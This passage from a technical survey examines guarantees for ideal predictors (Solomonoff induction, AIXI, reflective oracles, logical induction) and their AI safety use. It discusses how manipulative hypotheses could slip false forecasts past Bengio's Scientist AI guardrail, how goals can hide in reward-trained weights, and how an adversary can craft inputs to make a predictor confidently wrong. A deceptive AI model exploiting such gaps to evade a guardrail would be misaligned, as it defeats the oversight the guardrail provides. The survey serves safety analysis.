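Here $d$ is roughly the number of queries the predictor can answer, and $\Psi$ measures how quickly harmful patterns of error become rarer as $d$ grows. $N$ is the number of these patterns, $K_0$ allows for starting weights that happen to favour them, and $K_t$ allows for what training adds. Since $d$ is astronomically large, the last term should overwhelm the others unless $\Psi$ is tiny. It could be tiny if harmful errors hardly affect the loss, as with a flaw in judging situations that seldom come up in training.

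Nobody can compute $C$ or $R$ for a real system. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute a claim that $R$ is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit that Bengio co-leads, describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. One of those conditions is that both numbers are small, which the paper supports with informal arguments and no experiments.

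### Harm that the theorem does not count

The definition of a dangerous predictor uses the ideal posterior $P_n$ to judge how likely harm is, so it does not count hazards that $P_n$ misses. If manipulative hypotheses controlled $P_n$, a predictor that copied their false forecasts would pass as safe. Bengio and colleagues respond that a posterior that gave substantial probability to a malicious agent would also predict the harm that agent was going to do, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This response works if the hypothesis describes the agent's plans openly, but not if the agent also controls what the hypothesis predicts about harm.

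They also have to assume that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, because small permitted risks can accumulate. Suppose each answer may raise the log-odds of harm by up to 0.1 and the effects add up. After 70 answers, a risk of one in a million could become about one in 900. A real system would need a limit on the total increase, and the paper leaves the design of that limit to later work.

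*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that an honest answer can itself be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might truthfully describe a plan that begins with building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is meant to prevent this, and it would work if the predictor recognised the danger and the designers' definition of $H$ covered it. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* adds that no theorem about training can stop somebody from connecting the predictor to code that pursues goals. Bengio and colleagues agree that their proof doesn't cover misuse or agents built on the predictor. They argue that putting any goals in separate code at least makes those goals visible, whereas goals can be hidden in the weights of a reward-trained network. LawZero says it is now researching how to extend the predictor to agents.

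## Objections to taking Solomonoff induction as the ideal

Most of these guarantees are only as good as the ideal predictor they rely on, and several philosophers and computer scientists doubt that Solomonoff induction is the right ideal. The most familiar objection is to the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to the predictor's total log loss, but it can reverse any particular forecast.

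Suppose the data so far are a thousand zeros. On an ordinary machine, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the one that prints a thousand zeros and then switches to ones, so Solomonoff induction predicts another zero. But someone could design a universal machine on which the program that switches to ones is a single bit long, and Solomonoff induction using that machine would predict a one.

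One answer is to ignore whatever depends on the choice of universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts something as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every such machine. This removes the arbitrariness, but it also rules out every forecast of the next bit, because after any finite record some machine makes a one almost certain and another makes a zero almost certain. Only statements about the long run and bounds with unspecified constants remain.

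Averaging over all the universal machines also leaves a choice to make. Young proves that such an average is just Solomonoff induction on some other universal machine, so choosing weights for the machines replaces choosing a machine.

The usual answer to the objection that predictions depend on the choice of universal machine is that this dependence shrinks as data accumulate. Li and Teng prove that even an imperfectly trained predictor keeps an average-case guarantee when the machine changes, although a 10-bit difference between machines can multiply the allowance for training error by about a million. For an agent, however, more data may not help at all.

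### A bad machine is worse for an agent

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how the wrong machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however foolish. Take a universal mixture $\xi$ over environments and a computable policy $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing actions. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of zero for ever after the first departure. Then mix the two:

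$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps some weight.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical forecasts, so no observation changes their relative weights, and $\nu$'s share of the mixture $\xi'$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that departing from $\pi$ would end its rewards permanently. With rewards between 0 and 1, departing is worth at most about 0.0099 per step, so the agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior.

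For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. An agent with the corresponding dogmatic prior will keep averaging a reward of 1/3 per bit, while guessing at random would average 1/2. An agent that maximised only its next reward would not get stuck this way, because it would have no reward to lose by deviating from $\pi$ as soon as it expected $\pi$ to get the next bit wrong.

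This agent's data could not reveal any fault in its predictions. $\xi'$ gives every sequence at least $\varepsilon/2$ times the probability that $\xi$ gives it, so switching from $\xi$ to $\xi'$ adds fewer than eight bits to the total log loss. The agent's forecasts match those of $\xi$ on the path it takes. But it never tests its false belief about the other actions, whereas a sequence predictor sees the next bit whatever it forecasts.

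A different construction makes an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps indifferent between all its actions. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Every program on the new machine begins with $m$ random bits, and a 1 in position $t$ swaps the agent's action at step $t$. Since every string of $m$ bits is equally likely, the agent's choices make no difference to what it expects. This machine is easy to dismiss as unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. A dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss, since the machine that defines it can need only a few extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

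These constructions also undermine the usual claims that AIXI is optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring intelligence by average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if it uses the same prior as the test. With a different prior it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and for some choice of test prior, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard, because for any other policy, some computable environment gives the first policy full reward and the other none from the point where their actions first differ.

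Defenders could rule out such machines by requiring short programs that translate between the chosen machine and a reference machine in both directions, but they would then have to justify the reference machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid this by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists.

Extra exploration is a more successful remedy. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, BayesExp, that explores enough for its average shortfall from the best achievable reward to approach zero on any machine. But an agent can meet this standard by entering a trap, because the best reward achievable from inside the trap may be very low. BayesExp also has to try actions known to be very likely harmful or dangerous, which makes it a poor remedy for safety purposes.

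### Two requirements that conflict

Putnam's argument shows that any computable predictor fails on the sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts. Sterkenburg presents this as a conflict between two reasonable requirements, which no predictor can meet at once. A universal predictor should be able to learn every computable pattern, and it should be computable, since otherwise it is hardly a method at all.

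The first requirement need not assume that nature is computable. Sterkenburg compares a weaker version to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction succeeds if any method can. People can use only computable methods, so it would be enough to predict about as well as each of those, wherever the data come from. The log-loss bound guarantees this, but the mixture that achieves it is uncomputable, so people cannot use it.

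Levin's framework only seems to avoid the conflict. A computation can approximate its universal mixture from below, but Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no computation can approximate the forecasts in the same way.

Suppose a computable predictor could learn every computable sequence. A program could then write 1s until its computation shows that the predictor's forecast for another 1 exceeds 1/2, write a 0, and repeat these steps forever. The forecast must eventually exceed 1/2 each time, because a sequence that ends in an endless run of 1s is computable and the predictor would learn it. The program's sequence is also computable, yet the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable sequence.

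Widening the class to all limit-computable predictors fails too, because Putnam's argument also applies to that class. In practice, anyone using such a predictor would have to decide when to stop refining each forecast. If a program makes this decision, the whole method is computable and so cannot be universal, and if no program can make it, the method cannot be carried out.

A defender can accept that Solomonoff induction is incomputable and keep it as a theoretical standard. Sterkenburg asks why anyone would then prefer it to a plain mixture of all computable probability distributions, which is simpler and avoids semimeasures. Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for real systems to approximate. But every computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine, namely one that runs only that predictor within the limits on program length and running time. The advice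 to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no method until someone defends a particular choice of machine.

### A dilemma about approximation

As Sterkenburg notes, the philosopher Sven Neth has combined the objections about the choice of universal machine and about computability into a dilemma. Defenders answer the first objection by saying that different universal priors converge, and the second by saying that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that they cannot rely on both answers, because the approximations need not converge.

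The convergence follows from a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two probability distributions agree on which events have probability zero, each assigns probability one to their forecasts converging as data accumulate. Universal priors, once rescaled into proper probabilities, meet this condition because each dominates the others. Computable approximations may not meet it because, by Putnam's argument, each assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, and another may assign that sequence a high probability.

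In a simple case, one predictor always assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being zero, and another starts with half its weight on fair coin flips and half on endless zeros. If the data are all zeros, the second predictor assigns probability 0.9995 to another zero after ten bits, while the first stays at 1/2. The second predictor assigned probability 1/2 to this permanent disagreement before any data arrived.

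If defenders accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are possible, those approximations will all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, though the theory was meant to rule out none. Defenders could also say that a reasoner's real prior is uncomputable and that the approximation merely represents it, but it is hard to see what would make that true of a person or a computer.

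The dilemma shows that sensible approximations may disagree, but not that they will. Two Bayesian mixtures that include the true source will both converge to it. This convergence may be all a working forecaster needs, but relying on it means assuming more about the world than that it is computable.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) rejects the argument that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Some supporters accept this argument because the universal prior favours short programs and the predictor learns every computable source, so a preference for simplicity appears to explain the predictor's success. Sterkenburg rejects the argument again in the 2026 chapter.

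The proof of success needs only dominance, which any positive weights provide. Suppose we move half the total weight to a hypothesis that takes a million bits to specify, and halve the weights of all the others. The log-loss bounds for the other hypotheses rise by one bit, and the predictor still learns every computable source. Sterkenburg adds that many other random sources could replace the fair coin flips fed to the machine and yield the same class of predictors. With such a source, a shorter program need not be more probable. On this view, the theory's real assumption is effectiveness, roughly that some computation can describe the source of the data.

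A defender can reply that the weights still determine how quickly the predictor learns, and that weights of $2^{-K}$ are hard to improve on. A standard theorem shows that any other weights a computation can approximate from below exceed these by at most a constant factor. This is a good reason to use $2^{-K}$ when we know nothing about which hypotheses matter. But the constant can be enormous (about $2^{999{,}999}$ in the example above), and the theorem does not imply that the world is simple.

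### A reasoner smaller than its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object to placing the reasoner outside its world. They compare a person playing a video game, who can hold the whole game in mind and affects it only through a controller, with a robot that is part of the world it is trying to change. The robot is smaller than its world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of that world. Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of complete hypotheses and rules out those that do not fit the data, but the robot has no room for even one complete, true hypothesis.

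Some critics object that AIXI defines intelligence using an agent much bigger than its environment, and so leaves out the situation they want to understand. They don't object to the amount of computation AIXI would need, since they also value other models that nobody could run.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that the log-loss bound still holds when no hypothesis is true. But in that case the weights on the hypotheses may oscillate forever, the forecasts may be badly calibrated, and conclusions about averages, hidden variables and causes may be wrong.

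Suppose a coin is fair, but a predictor has only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, and starts by giving them equal weight. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. Whenever heads lead by ten, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the predictor forecasts heads with a probability of almost 2/3. The lead will eventually reverse, and the predictor will become just as confident in the other hypothesis. This repeats for ever, although the predictor's total log loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit. One response is to use incomplete models, which describe some features of the data and leave the rest open.

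The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They test it on a very simple world that returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as the reward. Although a person would soon spot the pattern, for some sequences of actions joint AIXI's forecasts of the reward never settle on the right answer, and the probability it gives to the whole run of rewards tends to zero.

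Those sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Rescaling the forecasts to sum to one fixes the problem for this world and every other deterministic one, but whether it also works for worlds with randomness is an open question.

Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI, which shares a reflective oracle with its environment, as an excellent and perhaps underrated solution, mainly because it is limit computable. But they call its unlimited computation a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

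### Reasoning before the calculation is finished

Assuming unlimited computation also leaves out the uncertainty every real reasoner has about what follows from their beliefs. For example, someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Demski and Garrabrant point out that both AIXI and agents with a reflective oracle know every consequence of their beliefs.

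Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner could instead start with an incoherent but computable set of probabilities and update them on each new proof. However, no computable set of probabilities is consistent with all of mathematics, so every hypothesis it starts with is wrong. Its beliefs can then swing back and forth without settling, as they can when a reasoner considers only two hypotheses about a coin and both are wrong.

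*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces perfect coherence with a standard that a computable reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, a slow process supplies new theorems, and traders buy and sell at the current prices. The traders are strategies that a program can compute fairly quickly (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. If no such trader can exploit the prices, the reasoner is a logical inductor.

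Suppose the market always puts a 20% probability on a distant digit of π being a 7. A trader could sell shares at 20 cents each that pay a dollar if the digit is a 7. About one in ten would pay out, so the trader would make about \$100 on every 1,000 shares. It could limit its risk by waiting for earlier digits to be calculated before selling more. To be a logical inductor, the market has to move its prices towards 10%, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits better.

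The algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, and each day it looks for prices at which this trader would not trade. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main theorem, that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that supplies the theorems.

A logical inductor can learn a pattern long before anyone proves the individual cases. For example, if a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the inductor comes to assign this high probability without running the program each time. It also learns to predict its own current probabilities and to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones. In the limit, its probabilities are logically consistent and dominate Solomonoff's universal mixture. Putnam's argument still applies, because the inductor's probabilities are computable on each day but not in the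 limit.

The theory of reflective oracles has no account of what to believe while a calculation is still running. Logical induction supplies one, although Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to prioritise some questions over others.

Logical induction's guarantees also concern the long run, and the known bounds on how soon they take effect are poor. Someone could change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, in any computable way, and it would still be a logical inductor. Like Solomonoff's error bound, these guarantees allow a serious mistake during an important decision.

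## How exact ideal predictors cope with adversarial and partly unpredictable data

Much real data only partly follows a rule. Suppose a system sees photographs of handwritten characters, each followed by a label naming the character. No simple program generates the photographs, and an attacker might choose them, but a fairly simple rule connects each one to its label. A good predictor should still learn that rule. Solomonoff's error bound does not guarantee this, because it assumes that a computable source produces all the data.

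A simple example of partly unpredictable data is a string of bits, such as 00 11 11 00 11, in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits can be anything. A child would soon predict the even bits perfectly. Marcus Hutter asked in 2004 whether Solomonoff induction would too. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that the ordinary version can fail, but the version whose probabilities for the next bit sum to one succeeds.

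### Odd bits that mislead Solomonoff induction

The universal mixture $M$ still predicts the even bits well under the obvious attack, in which an adversary always picks the odd bit that $M$ considers less likely. $M$ loses at least one bit at each odd position, or at least $n$ bits over $n$ pairs. One of $M$'s hypotheses treats the odd bits as coin flips and copies them at the even positions, so it loses exactly $n$ bits. By dominance, $M$'s total loss exceeds $n$ bits by at most the length of that hypothesis's program, so $M$ can lose at most that many bits across all the even positions. To cause more loss there, the adversary has to let $M$ predict the odd bits better than chance.

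Lattimore and colleagues instead use the probability that $M$ gives to the output ending. They build the odd bits in blocks, each with a threshold $2^{-n}$. To write a block, they run all programs in parallel and estimate the probability that $M$ gives to each continuation. These estimates can only rise. As soon as the estimate for one value of the next bit exceeds $2^{-n}$, they write the other value.

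Each bit written this way abandons more than $2^{-n}$ of the probability, so the process can write at most $2^n$ bits before it waits forever for an estimate that never reaches the threshold. At that point, the two possible continuations have a combined probability of at most $2^{1-n}$. But the block itself is much more probable than that, because a short program can print it by running this same process, and that program only needs to contain the number $n$. Given the block, the probability that anything follows is therefore at most about

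$$2^{\,1-n+K(n)},$$

up to a constant factor. If $n$ is 20 and $K(n)$ is 9 bits, this is about one in a thousand. Nearly all of $M$'s weight is on programs that have stopped printing.

The adversary then starts another block with a smaller threshold, and so on. The example's sequence is this one with every bit written twice. Each stuck program has a version that doubles its output and gets stuck just before the second copy of its last bit, and this version is only a constant number of bits longer. At infinitely many even positions, $M$ therefore gives at least some fixed probability to the sequence ending there, so its forecast for the right bit does not converge to 1.

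This failure is milder than it sounds. The probability of the wrong even bit still tends to zero, while that of the right bit stays above a fixed positive number. Someone who just picked the likelier bit would eventually always be right. Rescaling the forecasts removes the problem:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(1\mid x) \;=\; \frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

Lattimore and colleagues prove this by considering the programs that break the copy rule. If we cut off such a program's output at the first break, it describes a finite string and the point where that string ends. That takes more information than describing a longer sequence that begins with the same string. Along any infinite sequence, the weight of the first kind of description tends to zero relative to that of the second, so the rescaled forecast for the right bit tends to 1. Solomonoff had long argued for rescaling, and this was apparently the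 first theorem about prediction to depend on it.

The proof covers any rule that a program can always evaluate, but it gives no rate of convergence, so learning could take arbitrarily long. Lattimore and colleagues also left open whether $M_{\text{norm}}$ learns partial rules that give probabilities instead of definite answers.

### When the odd bits are an agent's own actions

The same difficulty arises when an agent predicts its own actions along with their results. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives a reason to want such an agent. Its example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them, so it would keep going back into those rooms planning to behave properly. An agent that predicted its actions could learn that it loses control there.

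However, AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can express. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions of their joint version of AIXI as if an adversary had picked them. In the world that returns each action as the reward, the actions are the odd bits and the rewards are the even ones, so joint AIXI's failure there follows from the counterexample. Ordinary AIXI has "return the action" among its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the whole run of rewards stays above a fixed positive number. The probability joint AIXI gives to the same run can tend to zero, so its mixture does not dominate ordinary AIXI's.

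The two mixtures differ in what changes their weights. In the joint mixture, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the actions well, even if it predicts rewards poorly. Wyeth and Hutter show that a third mixture, which updates each hypothesis's weight only on its forecasts of what follows the actions, dominates both of the others. This looks like a promising repair, but they mention it only in an aside.

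Rescaling fixes the failure in deterministic environments because a program can always compute the environment's next response from the history, as the proof by Lattimore and colleagues requires. This result doesn't give a convergence rate either.

A reflective oracle removes the need to treat the agent's actions as hostile, because the agent's policy then belongs to the class that the agent predicts. Good forecasts may still not lead to good choices. In an example from Wyeth's essay, an agent that swims very well wants to reach another island, but is unsure whether it would choose to swim or sink once in the water. It may never jump in, and so never find out. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in its own future choices acts almost optimally, but has since reported that the proof is broken.

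### Correcting the predictor only where the rule applies

A reflective oracle also helps when an adversary actually chooses the odd bits, even if no program in the class can match the adversary's behaviour. Kusum proves this for $\xi$, the standard reflective version of Solomonoff induction, and also bounds the errors.

The proof compares $\xi$ with a hypothesis $\nu$ that makes the same forecasts as $\xi$ at odd positions and gives probability 1 to a copy of the last bit at even positions. This argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction because $M$'s hypotheses must be approximable from below by a computation, and the corresponding hypothesis would have to contain $M$'s own forecasts, which cannot be approximated this way. A program with a reflective oracle can compute $\xi$'s forecasts to any desired accuracy, adjust them and draw a bit with the resulting probability. So $\nu$ belongs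 to the reflective class, and $\xi$ dominates $\nu$.

The rest is subtraction. On every sequence, $\xi$'s total log loss exceeds $\nu$'s by at most $K+C$ bits, where $K$ is the length of a program for the rule and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the rule. At odd positions the two lose the same amount, whatever the bits are, so those losses cancel. At even positions $\nu$ loses nothing as long as the rule holds. Therefore

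$$\sum_{t\ \text{even}} -\log_2 \xi(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;\le\; K+C.$$

Kusum gives no value for $C$, but if $K+C$ were 50 bits, for example, $\xi$ would make at most 50 wrong guesses at even positions, even if the adversary read every forecast before choosing each odd bit. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether $M_{\text{norm}}$ satisfies a bound of this kind.

Learning algorithms that run on real computers use the same idea when they combine forecasts from "specialists", which may abstain when they have nothing to contribute. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) includes a version of this problem in which the learner has to do about as well as each specialist on the steps where that specialist makes a forecast. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth's *Putting Bayes to sleep* explains the solution, which is to treat an abstaining specialist as if it agreed with the combined forecast,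 so that its weight stays the same. If the learner starts with 1,024 equally weighted specialists, its log loss on the steps where a given specialist makes a forecast exceeds that specialist's by at most 10 bits.

This method needs no oracle, but it covers only the specialists on its list. No program can list all the computable partial rules and nothing else, for much the same reason that none can do so for the computable probability distributions. Kusum's theorem covers all the computable partial rules at once.

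### Rules that give a range of probabilities

Kusum's main theorem also covers rules that only narrow the next bit's probability to a range. A rule might put the chance of rain after a dry day between 10% and 30%, and leave the chance after a wet day open. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper limits that the rule computes from the history. When the rule doesn't restrict the probability, $l = 0$ and $u = 1$. The comparison hypothesis keeps $\xi$'s forecast if it lies within the range, and otherwise moves it to the nearer limit.

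Let $d_t$ be the distance from $\xi$'s forecast at step $t$ to the permitted range, and $K(l,u)$ the length of the shortest program that computes both limits. For every source $\mu$ whose probabilities stay within the range,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^{\,2}\right] \;\le\; \big(K(l,u)+C\big)\ln 2.$$

The source need not be computable, and it can react to the forecasts.

The proof uses the fact that moving a forecast to the nearer limit always reduces the expected log loss. Suppose $\xi$ forecasts a 50% chance of rain when the upper limit is 30%. If the true chance is 30%, moving the forecast down to 30% saves 0.12 bits on average. If the true chance is 10%, it saves 0.36 bits. The smallest possible saving is the KL divergence from the corrected forecast to the original, which is at least $2d_t^2$ nats by a standard inequality. Dominance limits the total saving, so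 the squared distances have a finite expected sum.

If $K(l,u)+C$ is 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that fall outside the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,470. Solomonoff's theorem gives the same figure for a source with a complete 100-bit description, so the unpredictable part of the data does not increase the bound.

When the two limits coincide at some positions, the rule gives exact probabilities there. The theorem therefore answers, for the reflective predictor, the question about probabilistic rules that Lattimore and colleagues had left open. An appendix extends it to events over the next $m$ bits, such as whether at least one of the next ten will be a 1. The bound then becomes

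$$m\,\big(K + \lceil \log_2 m \rceil + C\big)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ now includes the description of the events. For forecasts about the next 1,000 bits, it is more than 1,000 times as large as for the next bit alone.

### Incomplete models

An incomplete model constrains some features of the data and leaves the rest open. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines one as a set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. A Bayesian would normally have to decide how likely each member is, but an incomplete model leaves this open. For example, a model might require each of a sensor's three possible readings to have a probability of at least 10%. This describes any world observed through a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time.

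Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, subject to a technical condition, some forecaster learns every true one. With probability one, its forecasts get arbitrarily close to the distributions that each true model allows. The result holds even if the data source reacts to the forecasts.

The construction adapts the betting market used in logical induction, which limits how much any one gambler can win. Each model has its own gamblers, whose bets make money if the model is true and the market's forecast lies outside the set of forecasts the model allows. If the forecasts kept straying from what a true model allows, its gamblers would win without limit, so the forecasts must converge to the set that model allows.

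Kosoy's theorem is more general than Kusum's. It allows more than two symbols and a much wider variety of constraints, and its forecasts cover the whole future. Kusum's theorem applies only to computable ranges for two symbols, but it bounds the errors and shows that a standard ideal predictor learns incomplete models without being given a list of them.

An agent needs a way to choose actions as well as make forecasts. Kosoy and the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor extended incomplete models into infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over all the environments it considers possible. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* uses a small example to show why learning from observations needs extra care under this rule. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it gets a reward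 of 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

| Policy | Expected reward in the first environment | Expected reward in the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better policy is to always say "tails". But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that only looks ahead sees no difference between the answers, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. To keep to its policy, it has to remember what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails.

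### Calibration on every sequence

The guarantees so far require that some rule holds. Kusum also proves a calibration guarantee that holds on every sequence. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which it forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

No forecaster can guarantee exact calibration against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, describe an opponent who makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Their solution, smooth calibration, is to pool forecasts that are nearly the same. Against this opponent, a forecaster could alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. The weather would then alternate too, so it would rain on half of the days with a forecast close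 to 50%. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can achieve smooth calibration against any opponent, without randomising and even if it reveals its forecasts in advance.

The reflective predictor is smoothly calibrated in a similar sense. Within any chosen range of forecasts, such as 25% to 35%, those near the edges get less weight. If the total weight of the forecasts in the range grows without limit, the weighted average gap between outcomes and forecasts tends to zero. The proof again uses a comparison hypothesis. If events with forecasts near 30% kept happening 40% of the time, a hypothesis that raised those forecasts slightly would outperform the predictor by an ever-growing margin. But the predictor dominates the class containing that hypothesis, so the margin has a limit.

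Convergence can be slow. If the comparison hypotheses take 50 bits to specify, Kusum's inequality allows an average gap of about 12 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts in the range, and about 4 after 100,000. Calibration is also a much weaker requirement than accuracy. The forecaster that hovers around 50% is smoothly calibrated, even though the weather obviously alternates.

More computing power cannot make the total smooth calibration error negligible. Ji and Gu (2026) prove in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that an adversary can force any forecaster to accumulate an expected error of at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ forecasts, or about 58 over a million. Fair coin flips would not achieve this, because the forecaster could cancel past errors with small adjustments. The adversary tracks how far the number of 1s is above or below the sum of the forecasts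 and biases the next outcome in the same direction, which increases the error each adjustment introduces. If the gap reaches $\sqrt{T}/3$, the adversary repeats one outcome until the end so that the gap cannot shrink. The total error grows without limit, although the average error per forecast still goes to zero.

### Errors that the bounds allow

The finite bounds on partial rules limit only the total loss. If $K+C$ is 50 bits, the predictor could incur nearly all of that loss on a single even-numbered bit by giving the right value a probability of about $2^{-50}$.

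An attacker who controls the odd bits could try to cause this. Suppose a short program prints a particular series of odd bits and copies each one for a long time, then breaks the copy rule as a natural result of how it runs, like the agents in the malign prior argument. The attacker writes exactly those odd bits. Hypotheses that treat the odd bits as coin flips lose half their weight relative to this program with each pair, so the program soon outweighs them. A version of the program that always keeps the rule also fits the data, but may be almost 50 bits longer. When the shorter program breaks the rule, the predictor could be almost certain of the wrong bit, after a long and nearly perfect record on the even bits.

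The theorems also assume that the predictor sees each outcome before making the next forecast. If a system labels 10,000 photographs before anyone checks the first label, it could make the same mistake on all of them, and the limit of 50 wrong guesses would not apply. Logical inductors have a similar restriction. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's average error on a series of questions tends to zero if there is time to compute each answer before the next question. Kusum notes that without that feedback, a related theorem shows only that the average error keeps returning close to zero.

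Protecting one particular forecast requires a further assumption about the weights at that moment. For instance, if hypotheses that keep the rule held at least a thousandth of the total weight, the predictor would give the right bit a probability of at least one in a thousand. The theorems do not guarantee even that much, because an attacker can change how the weight is divided by choosing the odd bits.

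## What is lost when the predictor is only approximately ideal

These guarantees hold only for exact predictors, which nobody can run. The closest practical counterpart is a neural network trained to minimise log loss on varied data. If training worked perfectly, the network's forecasts would match those of a Bayesian mixture, and with the right data that mixture would be Solomonoff induction. Real training falls short of the optimum, and a network whose average loss is very close to optimal can still predict far worse than the ideal in rare situations.

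### Why log-loss training leads to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose training repeats three steps. It picks a task $\nu$ at random with probability $w_\nu$, lets the task generate a sequence $x$, and adjusts the model $\rho$ to lower its log loss on $x$. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, work out what the best possible model would be. The model receives the sequences without any label for the task, so its data come from the mixture

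$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x),$$

and its expected log loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[-\log_2 \rho(x)\right] \;=\; H(\xi) + \mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The entropy $H(\xi)$ is the mixture's own loss, and no model can reduce it. The KL divergence is zero if $\rho$ equals $\xi$ and positive otherwise. A perfectly trained model is therefore the Bayesian mixture over its training tasks, and its prior for each task is the frequency with which training picked that task.

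Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. After one head, Bayes' rule gives the first coin a probability of 90%, so the chance of another head is 82%. Among the training sequences that begin with a head, 82% continue with another, so training on log loss pushes the model towards that figure without anyone programming the calculation into it.

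Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that the argument requires a model that can represent the mixture and a training process that finds it. They also prove that the model needs some memory of the sequence so far. Without memory, a model of the two coins could do no better than forecast 50% every time, however many parameters it had.

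If the tasks are random programs for a universal machine, the mixture is Solomonoff's. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trains networks on tasks of this kind. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that training a language model on vast and varied text is a heavily biased version of the same process, though they admit it is hard to say what counts as a task in internet text.

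### An average shortfall of η bits

Training can miss the mixture because the network is too small, there is too little data, or the optimiser settles on the wrong parameters. The shortfall, $\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$, is the extra log loss on a whole sequence, averaged over all the tasks, and we assume it is at most $\eta$. An $\eta$ of 0.01 bits would be extremely small for a model of ordinary text.

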